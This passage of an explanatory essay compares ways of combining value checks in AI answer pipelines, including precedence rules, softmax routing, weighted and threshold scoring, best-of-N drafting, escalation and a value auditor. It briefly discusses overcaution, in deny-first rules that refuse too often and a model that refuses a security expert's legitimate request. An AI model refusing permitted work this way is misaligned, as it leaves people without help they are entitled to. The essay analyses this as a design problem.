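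The main argument against deny-first rules is that they refuse too often, because one false alarm is enough to stop a good answer. Ranking actions also gives the most power to whichever module issues the strongest action. If the warmth module can deny an answer and the accuracy module can only edit it, warmth outranks accuracy.

### When two uncertain detectors fire at once

Precedence is harder to apply when the rules depend on uncertain detectors. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router that sends each question to a specialised model. A question about quantum tunnelling scores 0.52 on the maths detector and 0.89 on the science detector. Both scores exceed the threshold of 0.5, so both detectors fire. The maths rule has higher priority, so the question goes to the maths model even though the science score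 is much higher.

To fix this, the system makes the detectors' scores relative to one another. It computes exp(s/τ) for each score s, where τ is a constant, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With τ = 0.1 and a third category scoring 0.31, science gets 0.97, maths 0.02 and the third category less than 0.01. The paper reports 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04, which don't follow from its formula, but only science passes the threshold with either set of numbers.

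The paper also claims that at most one of k detectors can fire if the threshold is above 1/k. This is wrong for three or more detectors at ordinary thresholds. For example, rescaled scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 put two detectors above a threshold of 0.35. With a threshold of at least 0.5, at most one detector can fire, because two scores above 0.5 would add up to more than 1.

Competition suits a router, which has to pick one model, but it is a poor choice for value modules. An answer can both leak a name and give a dangerous dose, so picking only one winner would discard a correct warning. Confidence is also a poor way to rank the modules, since a 0.52 chance of a fatal dose matters more than a 0.89 chance of a cold tone.

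Another proposal by Liu and colleagues fits value modules better. They suggest writing the rules as a decision tree with a separate branch for the overlap, so that a question that sets off both detectors goes to a physics model. The software would reject a tree with no final "otherwise" branch. A hospital could similarly write a rule for answers that set off both the privacy and dose alarms, such as correcting the dose and then redacting the name. Liu and colleagues had not yet built the tree, but their language already lets developers list sample questions with the route each should take.

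A developer can check in advance whether two detectors overlap if each one measures how close a text's *embedding* (its position in a space of meanings) is to a central example. Detectors with cosine thresholds t₁ and t₂ can both fire on the same text if the angle between their central examples is less than arccos t₁ + arccos t₂. With both thresholds at 0.8, that is about 74°. Real questions may not fall in the overlap, so the developer still needs examples of questions that trigger both detectors.

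### Weighted scores and minimum thresholds

Weights let a large gain on one value make up for a small loss on another, which strict precedence never allows. The difficulty is choosing them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) tested a rule that generates several answers and picks the one with the highest value of

r − λc

where r is helpfulness, c is harm and λ is the weight on harm. When λ was too small, average harm exceeded the chosen limit. When it was too large, the answers stayed within the limit but lost helpfulness for no reason. The method calculates the λ that just meets the limit, so a developer can choose an acceptable level of harm instead of guessing a weight. But the limit applies to the average, and a single answer can still be very harmful.

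A weighted sum can also hide a serious failure behind high scores elsewhere, as Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. Shen and colleagues observed a similar effect when they used reinforcement learning to maximise an equally weighted sum of helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Helpfulness rose from 0.580 to 0.676, but honesty fell from 0.304 to 0.292 and truthfulness from 0.189 to 0.146.

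Bao and colleagues also point out that some compromises can't win under any weights. Suppose one answer scores 1 on privacy and 0 on warmth, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme answers always scores at least 0.5, while the compromise scores 0.45. Requiring at least 0.4 on each value would select the compromise.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes thresholds of this kind, requiring a minimum score on each secondary value and then maximising the main one. This follows from the hypothesis that once an answer is harmless enough, people no longer care whether it scores higher. The paper suggests setting the minimum at the score where another model starts to prefer the answers, then refining it with human feedback. The drawback is that a minimum of 0.85 rejects an answer scoring 0.849 and accepts one scoring 0.851,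 though no judge can measure warmth or privacy that precisely.

### Generating several drafts

All these rules work better with more drafts to choose from. If 30% of drafts pass every check, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five independent drafts passes (1 − 0.7⁵). Generating five drafts takes five model calls instead of one, and it doesn't help with a real value conflict, in which no draft can pass.

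eBay uses this method to write the summaries with which it contests payment disputes, according to Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration*. Its older system wrote one draft and passed it through separate gates for personal data and unsuitable content. Failures led to another attempt or to manual work. The new system writes several drafts in parallel and gives each a compliance score, the weighted average of its results on all the checks. It stops as soon as a draft reaches a set score. A typical run makes 5 attempts within 20 seconds and reaches 91% compliance.

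Averaging such checks is risky. With ten equally weighted checks, a draft that fails the privacy check completely and passes the other nine scores 90%. So a score of 91% could reflect minor formatting slips or a leaked address. A safer design would require every draft to pass the privacy check and use the average only to rank those that do. The published algorithm also returns the best draft when time runs out, even if it is below the required score, whereas the paper's diagram sends such cases to a person.

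eBay won 45.7% of disputes with the new system and 34.6% in a comparison group, but most of that gap comes from the mix of cases:

| Type of dispute | New system | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50.5% of 501 won | 48.7% of 708 won |
| Item not received | 30.3% of 152 won | 22.7% of 840 won |
| All | 45.7% of 659 won | 34.6% of 1,548 won |

Fraud disputes are easier to win, and they made up about three quarters of the new system's cases but under half of the comparison group's. With the same mix, the comparison group would have won about 43% of its cases. The gap then shrinks from 11 points to about 3, which could be due to chance. Sundar and Morabia warn that they didn't assign cases at random. They also published no tests of the system with single parts removed, so the results don't show that scoring several drafts works better than using separate gates.

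Choosing among drafts requires a reliable score for each rule. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of whether models can apply written policies, the guard model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B scored 23.6% when it judged a whole policy at once and 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time. Judging one rule is easier, so the scores aren't fully comparable. Still, they support checking each rule separately and combining the results by an explicit method, rather than having one judge do both.

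### Asking a person or the user

Escalation passes the decision to someone with authority or information the system lacks. Raghav and colleagues' "approve" decision does this by suspending the action until a named role, such as an administrator, accepts or rejects it. This suits rare, high-stakes actions such as deleting a production database, but works less well for a busy chatbot. If a hospital sends 2% of 10,000 daily answers to staff and each takes three minutes to review, the reviews take ten hours of staff time a day. Patients also have to wait, and tired staff may approve whatever they receive.

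Asking the user takes less work and sometimes removes the conflict. The chatbot with the shared ward screen could ask, "Is it all right to mention your diagnosis here?" But users can settle only what is theirs to decide, so a patient can give up her own privacy but not another patient's.

Bao and colleagues recommend applying hard limits such as privacy law first, then asking, declining to answer or escalating if facts or intentions remain unclear. In their example, a hospital compliance officer wants a quick briefing for the board about a suspected data leak. The system doesn't know whether the officer is authorised or what the leak exposed. It could draft a briefing without patient details and ask about both before adding more.

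Models seldom handle such cases well without help. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between groups of people or missing information. The models handled the difficulty properly in only 13.7% of the 364 responses, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The prompts were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

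The system also needs to record why it withheld an answer. Yang and colleagues distinguish "denied", where the rules forbid sending the message, from "blocked", where a rewritten message might have been acceptable but the system failed to produce one. Staff can often repair a blocked answer, but a denied one can't be sent unless someone changes the rule or the instruction.

### An auditor that finds which value lost

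After a stack produces an answer, an auditor can check which values remain in it. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, built one called VIVALDI. A model first states which of ten basic values, such as security or achievement, its advice should encourage or discourage. After it answers, another component identifies the values in the text. The auditor compares the two lists and labels each mismatch as missing, overexpressed or contradictory. A planner turns the labels into instructions, a rewriter follows them, and a verifier keeps the new version if it matches the stated values at least as well as the best version so far.

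On 500 requests for advice, the match between stated and expressed values, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.451 to 0.539 after one rewrite and 0.577 after two. Auditing the model's reasoning before it wrote the answer barely helped, raising the score from 0.432 to 0.444 after two repairs. This supports checking the final text, where the user would notice that a value was lost.

The score probably overstates the second rewrite's benefit, because the same kind of judge guided the rewrites and graded them. In blind comparisons with the original answers, people preferred the audited ones 68.0% of the time after one rewrite and 65.2% after two, excluding ties.

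The auditor enforces the model's stated values and can't set priorities itself, so a hospital would have to replace those values with its own list. The verifier checks only the overall match, so a rewrite that restores warmth but damages security can still pass. A separate minimum for each value would prevent this.

### Several values and one answer

Bao and colleagues argue against reducing values to a single score. A single score hides which value was overridden. Averaging the preferences of people who disagree can also produce an answer that suits none of them. In their example, a security expert asks for code to analyse a vulnerability. A model trained on one score tends either to refuse or to comply unsafely, when it should ask whether the expert has permission to test the system.

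A deployed system must return one answer even when no answer satisfies every value. Raghav and colleagues build this into their engine, which gives exactly one decision for every request. Refusing still ranks the values, because it puts helpfulness last, and so does asking the user a question, which puts caution above speed.

Any consistent ranking of a finite set of answers can be written as a single score, so using one number is not always the problem. For example, if each value has a whole-number score from 0 to 100, weights of 10,201 for privacy, 101 for accuracy and 1 for warmth reproduce strict precedence, because one point of privacy outweighs the largest possible combined gain on the other two. Bao and colleagues' objection applies to a simple sum with weights chosen for convenience, used as the only record of what happened.

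A developer can meet most of the objection by keeping the scores separate until the final choice and logging them with the rule used to make that choice. If warmth loses in nine out of ten logged conflicts, the hospital can decide whether it intended that. The log can't settle disagreements about what the ranking should be. The system can let each user set the ranking where it affects only that user, but the hospital has to choose a rule and take responsibility for it when others are affected.
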